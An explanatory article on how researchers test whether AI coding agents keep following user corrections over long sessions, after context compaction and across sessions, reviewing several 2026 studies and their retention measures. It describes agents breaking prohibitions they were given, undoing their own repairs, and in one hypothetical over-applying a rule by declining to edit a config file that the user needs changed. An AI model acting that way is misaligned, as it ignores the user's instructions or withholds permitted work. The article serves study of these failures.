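# Measuring whether AI agents retain user corrections over long tasks and across sessions

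## Corrections, sessions and the limits of an agent's context

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. The user sets the task, watches some of the work and steps in when something goes wrong. This happens often with coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded sessions, reports that users push back after roughly 46% of their prompts. A correction is a message or other feedback telling an agent that it did something wrong or should do it differently from now on. Most people who give one expect the agent to still follow it an hour later and the next week. The agent may not, because of the way agents handle text, and researchers have begun to build tests that measure how much of a correction's effect lasts.

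### Agents and the context window

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program combines standing instructions and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. When the user writes again, the next prompt contains the whole earlier conversation, including the tool calls.

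The model keeps nothing between queries, so anything that should influence the next step must be in the prompt. The context window limits the prompt's size. It is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one query can involve, including both input and output. According to its model page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released in 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Current Claude models support a window of one million tokens.

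That is several long novels' worth of text, but an agent can still fill it. Reading a source file may add thousands of tokens, and running a test suite adds its log. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that average runs on some current benchmarks produce several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can hold. A larger window postpones the overflow, but models tend to recall information less accurately as the window fills, which Anthropic calls "context rot".

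### One correction, from the first message to the next session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a time limit to payment requests. The agent writes the limit into `config.yaml`, a file that another team also uses. The developer replies, "Do not touch the config file; put settings in the environment." The environment is the set of named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts.

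The correction can already fail at this point, because the agent may not have understood it. "The config file" could mean that one file or every file of its kind. "Touch" might or might not include reading. The correction could apply only to the payment limit or to every setting from now on. The developer may intend a standing rule while the agent treats the message as a request to fix one line. In either case, the agent restores the file and makes the program read the limit from an environment variable, so the immediate result looks the same.

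The developer then asks for a discount feature. The agent opens forty files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Two hours later, the correction is still in the prompt, word for word, but perhaps 300,000 tokens of tool output follow it. If the discount feature needs a setting, context rot alone could cause the agent to put it in `config.yaml`.

Before the window is full, the agent program frees space through compaction, which replaces the earlier working history with a shorter version. Usually, the program asks the model to summarise the work so far, then continues in a fresh context that starts from the summary. Most programs do this when the window is around 90 to 95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also re-reads up to five recently modified files, according to its documentation. Codex at first used a plain text summary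 but now receives a shorter list of items from OpenAI's servers. One of these items is encrypted, so an outside tester cannot check whether it contains the correction.

A summary may omit the developer's rule, and summaries do lose such instructions. Salle and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The agent can re-read its files from disk, but a rule that the user only typed exists only in the conversation. In the shop, the agent can still open the payment code after compaction and see that the time limit comes from the environment, but nothing in that code shows that the config file is off limits. The summary could also keep the advice about the environment and lose the ban.

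A session is one continuous conversation with an agent, and it may contain several tasks. OpenAI's glossary for Codex calls it a thread. Each new session begins with a fresh context window, so information carries over only through persistent memory, meaning notes, instruction files or databases that an agent can read in later sessions. Users write some of these, such as the instruction files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and the agent writes others for itself.

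If the developer does not put the rule in an instruction file, it lasts only if the agent saves it in its own notes. Anthropic lists four types of note for Claude Code, including "feedback", which is for corrections and approaches the user has confirmed. The agent saves only what looks useful for a future conversation, so some sessions produce no notes. Codex's memory feature is off by default. When it is on, according to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex writes notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for some time and skips short-lived sessions. A correction given in a five-minute session might therefore never be saved. OpenAI advises users to keep rules that must always apply in `AGENTS.md` or other checked-in documentation and to treat memories as a helpful extra.

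Even if the agent saved the rule, it may not retrieve it later. Suppose the developer starts a new session and asks for a newsletter feature, which also needs a setting. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever is less. The detailed notes are in separate files, which the agent opens when it judges them relevant. If the index entry reads "payment time limit: see notes", an agent working on a newsletter has little reason to open them. The notes also stay on one machine, so they are unavailable if the developer moves from a laptop to a cloud session. And when the main agent gives part of the job to a helper agent, the helper normally starts without the main conversation's notes.

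Retrieving a correction does not guarantee that the agent will follow it either. Anthropic describes both instruction files and notes as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially where instructions are vague or contradict each other. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "access–compliance gap" for the problem that an agent may retrieve a correction, even repeat it in its plan, and then deliver work that breaks it. A user who cannot accept that risk can write a hook, a small script that runs at fixed points and can block any edit to `config.yaml` regardless of the model's output. With the hook in place, an unchanged file is no longer evidence that the agent retained the correction.

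The last failure is the opposite one, in which the agent applies a correction too broadly. The developer has a second project, a hobby weather station, whose settings all belong in its config file. If the rule went into the personal instructions that apply to every project, the agent may refuse to edit the right file. Or the developer asks a month later for help with a typo in the shop's `config.yaml`, and the agent declines. Zhou and colleagues stress that some corrections express general expectations and others hold only for a particular project or situation, so an agent has to learn when a change is relevant as well as what the change is.

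### Kinds of correction

The sentence about the config file is both a prohibition and an instruction about how to work. Users also correct facts and single errors. These four kinds of correction differ in how long they apply and in what else the agent could rely on if the message disappeared.

| Kind | Example from the shop | How long it holds | Where else the agent might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
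| Fact | "The payment service waits 30 seconds, not 10." | Until the fact changes | Often in documentation or code |
| Single error | "You misspelled the variable name in this file." | Until the agent has fixed it | In the repaired file |
| Working method | "Put settings in the environment." | Until the user changes or withdraws it | In part, from the pattern of earlier work |
| Prohibition | "Do not touch the config file." | Until the user changes or withdraws it | Usually nowhere |

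Prohibitions are the corrections most easily lost, because obeying one leaves no trace. A file the agent left alone because of a prohibition looks the same as any other unedited file.

Working methods and prohibitions are largely what Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call side constraints. A side constraint is a user instruction that limits how a task may be done without changing its goal. It applies until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. Wang and colleagues classify side constraints by whether they govern the agent's actions, the information it may pass on, how it reaches a result, its preference among equally good solutions, or the form of its output. The ban on touching the config file restricts an action. The advice about the environment is closer to a preference, since the program would run with the setting in either place.

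One-off corrections and background facts fall outside that definition unless they imply a rule for later. To tell lasting instructions apart from one-off ones, Wang and colleagues suggest asking whether the instruction would still be in force if the user had moved on to another topic a few messages later. The ban on the config file would still apply, but the correction to the misspelled variable name would not.

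Users seldom label their corrections this way. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of conversational agents, draws on education research that distinguishes feedback on whether a result is correct, on the strategy behind it, and on how learners monitor their own work. If the developer had typed "that's wrong, put it back", that would have been feedback on the result alone. The agent could act on it at once but would have to guess the rule. A bare report that the program crashed gives the agent even less information. Some feedback does not come from a user's message. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) run experiments in which the agent sees a failing security test, without a description of the weakness behind it, and has to work out what it should have done.

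### Uptake, recall, compliance and retention

The agent moved the payment limit into the environment straight after the developer's message. This is uptake, which means following a correction as soon as it is given. Complying is easiest at this point because the correction is both the newest text in the prompt and what the agent is working on.

Recall means that the correction is in what the agent reads, or that the agent can retrieve it. A tester can check recall by asking, "What did I tell you about the config file?" Compliance means that the agent's action or output follows the correction where it applies. To check compliance, the tester can ask for the newsletter feature and look at where the agent put the new setting. An agent can pass either check and fail the other. It may quote the rule and edit the file anyway, or it may have lost the rule and still use the environment because the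 surrounding code does so or because that is common in the code it learned from.

Retention is the lasting effect of a correction on later behaviour, measured against what the agent would have done without it. Researchers use the word in different ways. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use "retention" to mean whether an instruction is still present in the summary after compaction, which is recall under the definitions above.

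The comparison in the definition is there because an agent that never repeats an error may never have been going to. Guo and colleagues express it with two rates. The baseline incidence rate is how often the error occurs on a later task when the agent never received the correction. The recurrence rate is how often it occurs on the same task after the correction. The difference is the retention gain:

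retention gain = baseline incidence rate − recurrence rate

In an invented example, agents are given 100 later tasks that each call for a new setting. The first agent edits the config file on 40 tasks if it has never been corrected and on 10 after a correction, a gain of 30 percentage points. The second edits the file on 3 tasks without a correction and on none after one. It edits the file less often than the first agent, but its gain is only 3 points, which could easily be chance. A third agent edits the file on 40 tasks in both conditions, so its gain is zero, but a user who watched only one of the 60 tasks without an edit would think the correction had worked.

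The gain cannot exceed the baseline, so if the agent rarely makes an error, the gain will be small even when the agent retains the correction. The gain is negative if the error becomes more frequent after the correction.

Everyday experience with an agent is misleading for the same reason. The developer wrote the correction because the agent had just edited the config file, but that edit may have been a rare accident. If the agent makes that edit in 3 runs out of 100, the following Monday's session would almost certainly have gone well without any correction, yet to the developer it looks as though the agent has learned.

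## How a delayed-probe test works

To find out whether a correction has a lasting effect, a tester gives the agent a later task in which the same error could occur, then runs that task with an agent that never received the correction. The later task is a delayed probe. It comes without a reminder, so the agent has to apply the correction unprompted. In the web shop, a complete test would go like this:

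1. The tester elicits the error by asking for a time limit on payment requests, and the agent writes the limit into `config.yaml`.
2. The tester corrects the agent: "Do not touch the config file; put settings in the environment."
3. The tester confirms uptake by checking that the agent restored the file and that the program now reads the limit from the environment.
4. The agent works on filler, such as the layout of the order page.
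5. The tester presents the probe, a newsletter feature that needs a setting, without mentioning where settings belong.
6. The tester gives the same newsletter task to an agent that never received the correction and compares how often each one edits the config file.

A model's output varies from run to run, so the tester repeats the sequence many times. Each step rules out a particular wrong explanation of the result.

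### Eliciting and correcting the error

A tester can wait for the agent to make a mistake or write one into the agent's history. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, wrote the same failed step into every model's history. If the models had made their own mistakes, the stronger models' mistakes would have been rarer and harder, so a comparison between models would also have reflected the difficulty of their mistakes. Guo and colleagues used the agents' own mistakes but started only from tasks that all of their agents had got wrong.

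The run that produced the error cannot also serve as the baseline, because selecting tasks that the agent failed over-represents runs that went badly by chance. Guo and colleagues measured this bias while building PRECEPT, a method that revises written security advice and keeps the revisions that appear to help. A revision with no real effect passed an early version of their check 68% of the time when they judged it on the runs used to select the tasks, and 12% of the time on fresh runs.

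The correction should have the same wording in every run, because replacing a stated rule with a bare report of failure would change what the test measures.

### Confirming uptake

An agent that repeats an error at the probe may have lost the correction or never taken it in. To tell these cases apart, the tester checks the agent's repair before moving on. The tester excludes runs without a successful repair from the comparison and reports how many there were.

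This check belongs at the end of the corrected task, because agents sometimes undo their own repairs. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, agents using a plan corrected an error in 84 runs on tool-calling tasks and later undid the correction in 13 of them. In another experiment, the testing program made the repair itself and then let the model continue. The model undid the repair at least once in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 runs ended with it undone. A tester who checked only at the moment of correction would have recorded uptake in these runs and attributed the later error to forgetting.

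Even a repair that lasts to the end may be due to luck. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) took 185 tasks that an agent had failed and presented each one three more times, allowing up to two attempts each time. When the agent stored nothing between these encounters, and so could not have remembered its repairs, 52.4% of the tasks it solved at the first encounter also succeeded at the second. When it stored a lesson from the failure, as a small set of additional model weights, the figure was 76.9%. The 24.5-point difference is roughly the effect of the stored lesson, though the two versions of the agent did not solve exactly the same tasks at the first encounter.

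### Filler and the end of the session

Testers place filler, which is unrelated work or text, between a correction and its probe. Without filler, a test in the same session measures little more than uptake, because right after the repair the corrected code is still near the end of the prompt and the agent can imitate it.

The filler tasks must not expose the agent to the same lesson again. If a filler task in the shop also needed a setting, the agent would see another environment variable or edit the config file a second time, and its result on the probe would no longer depend on the original correction alone. Guo and colleagues avoided this by using filler tasks that involved other kinds of security weakness. The amount of filler, in turns or tokens, can also change the result.

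The tester also decides whether to end the session before the probe. Only a probe in a new session depends on persistent memory, so testing both ways shows where the agent loses the correction. If the agent leaves the config file alone in the same session but edits it in a new one, it was able to follow the rule and failed to carry it over.

### Choosing the probe

The probe has to give the agent a chance to repeat the error. Fixing a typo on the order page doesn't require a setting, so an unchanged config file after that task isn't evidence that the agent retained the correction. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, turned reviewers' comments into written rules and reported that nine types of error did not recur in 74 exposures. Their exposure counts match the number of sessions left after each rule was written. For example,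 a rule from the first of the 11 sessions has ten exposures. But only four of the 11 sessions were mainly coding. In the others, the agent reviewed code, investigated incidents or did maintenance, and it may have had no chance to make many of these errors.

It also helps if the agent can learn the right answer only from the correction. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) used a code repository with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved one, but nothing in the code showed which. Over five runs per condition, agents in a new session always chose the wrong module without memory of the decision and never did with it. The result was the same for a frontier model and a smaller one.

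The agents without memory called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed, but all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing would produce that result about 3% of the time, so the models probably tended to pick one of the two modules. If the team had approved that module instead, the agents might have been right every time without memory, and the test would have shown no gain from memory. A tester can guard against this by approving each module in half of the runs.

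Testers also choose how closely the probe resembles the corrected task. Kansal and colleagues repeated the same task, which is the easiest case. Psychologists who study training distinguish near transfer from far transfer. *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* defines near transfer as improvement on a different task that draws on the same underlying processes, and far transfer as improvement on a task that has little or no overlap with the training. In the shop, a near probe could be a time limit for refunds. The newsletter feature is a farther probe, since only the rule about settings connects it to the payment code. An agent that passes the near probe but fails the far one has retained something, but perhaps only the narrower rule that payment limits go in the environment.

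Finally, the tester should define the error before seeing the agent's answer. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers first named the error they expected a faulty lesson in an agent's memory to cause. They then ran the agent with the lesson, without it, and with a corrected version. Annotators judged whether the named error occurred without knowing which version the agent had received, and the researchers recorded task success separately. Errors and task success need separate scores because an agent can finish the newsletter feature and still break the rule, or follow the rule and fail at the feature.

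### The run without a correction

The control run shows how much of an apparent improvement would have happened anyway. For example, in the teaching study *Examining the effects of self-regulated learning-based teacher feedback*, 35 learners of English received this feedback on their writing, and their average score rose by 8.27 points, from 67.50 to 75.77 at a delayed test. The control group also improved, from 65.90 to 71.80, so the difference between the two gains was only 2.37 points.

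Controls matter especially for claims about transfer. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* attributes the disagreement among studies of working-memory training mainly to whether they had a control group and what type it was. Meta-analyses that account for the type of control typically find no far transfer, and some find no near transfer either. Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control, so we can't tell how many of their nine types of error would have recurred without the rules.

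The control should ideally go through the same delay as the corrected agent, including the same filler, since a long conversation can affect the error rate by itself. *You don't have to tell a story!*, an experiment on correcting misinformation, tested corrected and uncorrected participants either immediately or later. The correction had less effect at the later test. Because uncorrected participants also took that test, the researchers could separate the fading of the correction from everything else that changes with time.

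The comparison agent can also be either one that never met the problem or one that met it, failed and received no correction. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested both. After one agent failed at a task, a second agent attempted a related task with the first agent's history from before a successful repair, its history from after the repair, or no history. On 100 pairs of insurance and consulting tasks, the second agent succeeded 23 times with the uncorrected history, 67 times with the corrected history and 42 times with no history.

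The agent therefore scored 44 points higher with the corrected history than with the uncorrected one, and 25 points higher than with a fresh start. Part of the 44-point gap arises because the failed history made the agent do worse than it did with no history. Of the 46 failures that the correction turned into successes, 22 were cases where the agent had also succeeded with no history. The retention gain uses the fresh start as its baseline because the question is whether the agent does better than if the episode had never happened. On a second benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, Zhang and Lin found no comparable benefit.

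It may do worse, in which case the gain is negative. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that a record of a failed tool call made all of them more likely to repeat the call. Over a fixed set of four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had read the error message. About 83% of the effect came from the text of the call being in the prompt, where the model could copy it. These models are much smaller than those behind current coding agents, but the experiment shows how a correction that quotes an error could make it more frequent.

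### Fourteen chains of security tasks

Guo and colleagues used all six steps in the study that motivated PRECEPT. They asked whether a coding agent that has fixed a security vulnerability goes on to write the same type of vulnerability again.

The tasks come from SeCodePLT, a collection of Python programming problems. Each task targets one entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness. In one such type, a program stores whatever its callers send without limit, so an attacker can fill up the memory. Functional tests check whether the code does its job, and security tests check whether it withstands the attack. SeCodePLT contains several variants of each problem, which together form a task family.

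The coding agents were Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code. All three ran on the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so Codex and Claude Code did not use their usual OpenAI and Anthropic models. Sharing a model makes the three programs easier to compare, but it also means that only one language model was tested for how well it retains corrections. A stronger model might have behaved differently in all three programs.

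Guo and colleagues built 14 chains of tasks covering 12 types of weakness. Each chain starts with a task on which all three agents wrote code that worked but was insecure. The researchers showed the agent its failing security tests and asked it to fix the code. The message listed the inputs, the expected results and what the code had done, but didn't name the weakness or suggest a fix. The chain continued only if the repaired code passed both the functional and security tests. After zero, three or six tasks on other types of weakness, the researchers gave the agent two probes involving the original type, one from the same task family and one from another.

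The agent met these probes under four conditions, which differ in what it could read about the earlier fix:

| Condition | What the agent could read about the fix |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing, because there was no earlier failure or fix |
| New session | Only what it had saved in its instruction files or memory |
| Same session | The conversation in which it made the fix |
| Own note | A note it had written in its instruction file when asked |

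Each agent did each probe five times per condition. Guo and colleagues counted a vulnerability when the code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. If V = 1 stands for that outcome and V = 0 for any other, their four measures are:

- fix rate = repairs that pass both kinds of test ÷ all attempted repairs
- baseline incidence rate = probability that V = 1 at the probe, with no earlier fix
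- recurrence rate = probability that V = 1 at the probe, after a fix
- retention gain = baseline incidence rate − recurrence rate

Code that does not work counts as V = 0, even if it is insecure. An agent could lower its recurrence rate by writing more broken code, so these measures need a check on how much of the code still works.

### What the agents retained

Three agents each ran on 14 chains, and they repaired the code in 36 of the 42 agent-chain pairs, a fix rate of 85.7%. For those 36 pairs, the agents wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs in a new session, averaged over both probes and all three distances, compared with 27.5% without an earlier fix. The retention gain was 0.8 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

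The two kinds of probe give very different results, which the averages don't show. Each table cell gives the recurrence rate, with the retention gain in brackets.

| Probe | Condition | No tasks in between | Three tasks in between | Six tasks in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family (baseline 36.7%) | New session | 35.6% (+1.1) | 35.8% (+0.6) | 30.6% (+6.1) |
| Same family (baseline 36.7%) | Same session | 13.9% (+22.8) | 17.1% (+19.4) | 15.4% (+21.1) |
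| Same family (baseline 36.7%) | Own note | 13.9% (+22.8) | 14.4% (+22.2) | 15.6% (+21.1) |
| Other family (baseline 18.3%) | New session | 21.7% (−3.3) | 18.9% (−0.6) | 17.8% (+0.6) |
| Other family (baseline 18.3%) | Same session | 20.0% (−1.7) | 24.0% (−5.1) | 25.1% (−6.3) |
| Other family (baseline 18.3%) | Own note | 13.9% (+4.4) | 15.6% (+2.8) | 16.7% (+1.7) |

While the fix stayed in the conversation, recurrence on the same family fell from 36.7% to 13.9%, or from 66 vulnerable programs in 180 runs (36 pairs, five runs each) to 25. This drop of 22.8 points means the correction removed about 62% of the expected errors (22.8 ÷ 36.7). After six other tasks, the drop was still 21.1 points, or 57% of the expected errors. Because the agents could write the secure version and apply it again, Guo and colleagues attribute the recurrence in new sessions to a failure of retention.

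The agents failed because none of them saved anything about the fix, even though their memory features were on, and none of the 36 later sessions contained any record of it. An agent without that record is in effect the baseline agent, and it makes the same errors at about the same rate. Gumaan saw a related effect when deleting a failed attempt and letting the model retry from a clean history. The deletion restored the exact prompt that had led to the failure, and the models repeated the failed call more often than under any other treatment.

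One new-session result looks like an exception. After six intervening tasks, the gain on the same family was 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. Memory is an unlikely explanation because the later sessions held no trace of the fix. The table contains 18 comparisons, so one could easily look reliable by chance.

On the other family, keeping the fix in the conversation did not measurably help, and recurrence was slightly above the baseline at all three distances. The agents may have learned how to repair one problem without learning the general rule. This is likely because the correction was a list of failing tests, which left the agents to infer the rule. A user who writes "always limit how much the cache can store" states the rule directly, and an agent might apply it to another family more easily. The study therefore does not measure how well agents retain corrections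 in a user's own words.

The other-family result is also harder to interpret because the baseline of 18.3% left little room for a gain, and because Guo and colleagues compared all three distances with a single baseline. If a longer conversation by itself makes insecure code more likely, that would lower the gain in the same session. A control run that included the same filler would have revealed this effect.

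Averaged over both families and all distances, the same-session gain is 8.4 points, which hides a gain of about 21 points on the same family and a loss of about 4 points on the other.

### Notes and more specific guidance

The own-note condition tests whether a new session can do as well as the old one if the agent writes the lesson down. Guo and colleagues asked each agent to record what it had learned in its instruction file, and the agents did so in 28 of 36 cases. On the same family, the notes worked about as well as the original conversation, with average gains of 21.1 to 22.8 points, even though the averages include the eight cases without a note. On the other family, the gains were between 1.7 and 4.4 points and could not be distinguished from zero.

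The content of the notes helps explain the difference, since 13 of the 28 tied the lesson to the functions or fields of the task the agent had just fixed. In a preliminary study of 135 fixes, Guo and colleagues pasted the failed code and its whole repair into the prompt of a new session, but this did not solve the problem. On the same family, it recovered between a third and two thirds of the benefit of staying in the original session, depending on the agent. On another family, it raised the share of secure, working code by 9 to 10 points for Codex and Claude Code but lowered it by 9 points for Qwen Code.

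To find out what wording would help, the researchers gave agents written guidance at six levels of detail. The agents received it at the probe, in a new session with no earlier fix. The table illustrates each level with a task that stores users' data in a shared cache, but the error rates cover all of the probes.

| Guidance | Example for the cache task | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5% |
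| General reminder | Follow good security practice | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from a published list | "Validate data length", among many others | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | Three principles about the range and length of data | 23.3% |
| Principle restated for a class of code | Limit the number and size of entries when callers' data goes into a shared store | 16.7% |
| Guidance for this task | Stop storing data once the cache reaches a maximum, and return False | 6.9% |
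| Description of the reference fix | The exact limits in the benchmark's own solution | 8.1% |

The published list comes from OWASP, a software security foundation. It addresses the weakness in 19 of the 27 different probe tasks, yet neither the full list nor the relevant principles produced a measurable improvement. Restating the same knowledge for a class of code removed about 39% of the expected errors (10.8 points), with little loss of working code. Guidance for the individual task removed about 75%, but it applies only to that task, and someone who already knew the vulnerability had to write it.

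These runs measure the effect of advice rather than retention, since the agents had no correction to retain. They do suggest that a note is more likely to help if it states when the rule applies and what the agent must do. "Be careful with settings" is probably too vague to help with the newsletter feature, and "the payment limit goes in the environment" is too narrow.

### Recurrence with PRECEPT's principles

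PRECEPT produces such wording automatically. It starts from published security principles, runs the agent on training tasks and looks for the cause of each failure. It then rewrites a principle for a class of code and keeps the new version only if new runs indicate that it helps without breaking too much code. Guo and colleagues developed a separate library of principles for each of the three agents, then reran the 14 chains, none of which came from the training families.

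When the agents received the library at the probe in a new session, they wrote the vulnerability in 11.5% of runs. This was a gain of 16.0 points, or about 58% of the expected errors, while the agents' own notes gave a gain of 12.5 points. However, the result does not show that the agents remembered this particular correction, because they carried over nothing from the fix earlier in the chain. The improvement came from lessons that PRECEPT had extracted from hundreds of other tasks.

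In a second version of the test, the agents had the library from the start. In 20 of the 42 pairs, they wrote secure, working code in all five runs on the first task, which left nothing to correct. In 17 pairs, the agents still made the error and fixed it, and there was an earlier chain for comparison. Recurrence in these pairs was 24.5%, compared with 32.0% without the library. These are the harder cases, because the agents had already made the error once despite having the library. Measuring how much the fix itself contributed would also require testing agents that had the library but no earlier fix.

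The chains consist of short tasks that each ask for a single function. Guo and colleagues also tried PRECEPT with Codex on adding features to existing software projects, where the agent made a median of 108 tool calls per task during training, compared with 9 on the short tasks. No library made the code measurably more secure on these larger tasks. The agent with a library developed for such projects wrote working but insecure code on 30 of the test tasks. It opened none of the library's documents on 10 of those tasks, and on 16 of the other 20 it did not return to them after its first edit.

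## How the distance between instruction and probe changes the result

In the PRECEPT study, a fix that stayed in the conversation helped with similar problems about as much after six other tasks as it did straight away. Distance can also be measured in tokens or turns. In the web shop, the agent could read a 50,000-token test log in a single turn, or exchange forty short messages with the developer that add only a few thousand tokens. Both push the rule about the config file further back, but they may not make the agent equally likely to forget it. What the text contains may matter too, for example if the agent has just read a dozen files that all take their settings from a config file.

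A test that changes several kinds of distance at once can show that compliance falls with distance, but not which kind is responsible. The experiments below mostly leave the instruction in the context, so the agent could still read it when it failed. Losing an instruction when the context is summarized is a separate problem.

### Preferences and rules after unrelated conversation

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 preferences, each expressed in three ways and paired with a later question. A user might say, "I don't like jazz," and later ask for travel tips for New Orleans. The questions are chosen so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. Between the preference and the question, the researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of real chatbot conversations on other topics. A language model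 judged the answers, and a manual check of 200 judgements found 5% wrong.

Accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% within five turns of filler, and it was close to zero between 30 and 300 turns for all the models in the main comparison. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but comparing scores with and without a reminder is still informative. On questions about restaurants, OpenAI's o1-preview followed the preference 50% of the time after 10 turns and 14% after 300. With a reminder in the prompt to consider the user's preferences, it scored 98% at both distances. The model could therefore still find the preference after 300 turns, but it seldom used it without the reminder. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91% with the reminder after 10 turns and only 5% after 300, so it probably could not find the preference at the longer distance.

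Newer models do much better over short conversations. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lasting rule such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then sent follow-up messages on the same subject without repeating the rule. On average, the models followed the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with no steady decline in between. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.4% and dropped 10 points from turn 3 to turn 12.

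However, twelve turns is short for an agent. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) scored every answer in 50-turn conversations, using rules that real users had given to chatbots. It excluded any rule that models tended to satisfy without being told, which roughly controls for baseline compliance. With a single rule given in the first turn, the accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% on average between the first and last turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. Deletion may explain some of the average decline, because the testing program dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window.

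### Eight rules at six depths

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested compliance at six depths in a conversation. It used 4,416 runs on 12 models, with 30 runs for most combinations of model, depth and condition. In each run, the model investigates a simulated fault in a web application and reads a policy file with eight rules at turn 2. The conversation then continues, mostly with generic requests to carry on, until the user asks for the probe, a detailed report on the incident, at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25.

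Three of the rules require every response to begin with "STATUS:", end with an audit marker, and include the incident number. The other five prohibit bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". A program can check all eight by searching the text, so scoring needs no judge.

Gamage ran the test under three conditions. In the first, the model had only the three tools it needed. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third replaced these with 20 descriptions of monitoring tools, similar in structure and length but without the cloud operations. Gamage tested only two models under the third condition.

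Gamage gives four models' compliance rates for individual rules. The table shows some of these rates from the condition without added material, each as the percentage of reports that followed the rule.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
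| Mistral Large 3: include incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5: end with audit marker | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Nemotron 120B: include incident number | 37 | 83 | 77 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

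The paper's main claim is that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements. In its headline figures, Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33% by turn 16, while its compliance with the requirement to include the incident number stayed at 100%. Mistral also used more code blocks as the conversation grew, but it obeyed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of reports at every length tested. Qwen often left out the audit marker from the start, and Nemotron included the incident number more often as the conversation went on. Gemma's compliance barely fell on any rule, even with the extra tool descriptions.

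For the other eight models, Gamage reports only how often they broke at least one rule. Without added material, that rate rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every run at every depth, so its results can't show whether distance has an effect.

### Prohibitions and requirements

All eight rules came from the same file, so they were equally far away when the model wrote its report. Distance alone therefore cannot explain why Mistral kept one rule and broke another. Gamage suggests that following a requirement reinforces it, because each answer that contains the incident number is an example for the model to copy. A ban on bullet points gets no comparable reinforcement from answers that leave them out, and once the model has used bullet points, it can copy those as well. The experiment cannot separate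 this effect from the original rule losing influence, because each model continued from its own earlier answers.

The rules also differ in how often a model would break them if it had never read the file. A model is likely to use bullet points in a long incident report but may seldom use "however", so near-perfect compliance with the rule against "however" may not show that the model retained it. Gamage ran no reports without the rules, so the effect of each rule is unknown. The rules are also arbitrary and concern only formatting, and it is untested whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade at the same rate.

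Agents can also become less likely to follow a requirement as a session goes on. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. Across 1,650 sessions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that started at 90% compliance (odds of 9 to 1) would fall to about 83% after ten more functions.

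The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and it was detectable in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it. The results still contradict a simple rule that requirements persist. They are also hard to reconcile with the copying explanation, because every compliant function gave the agent another example to follow.

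### Safe Turn Depth

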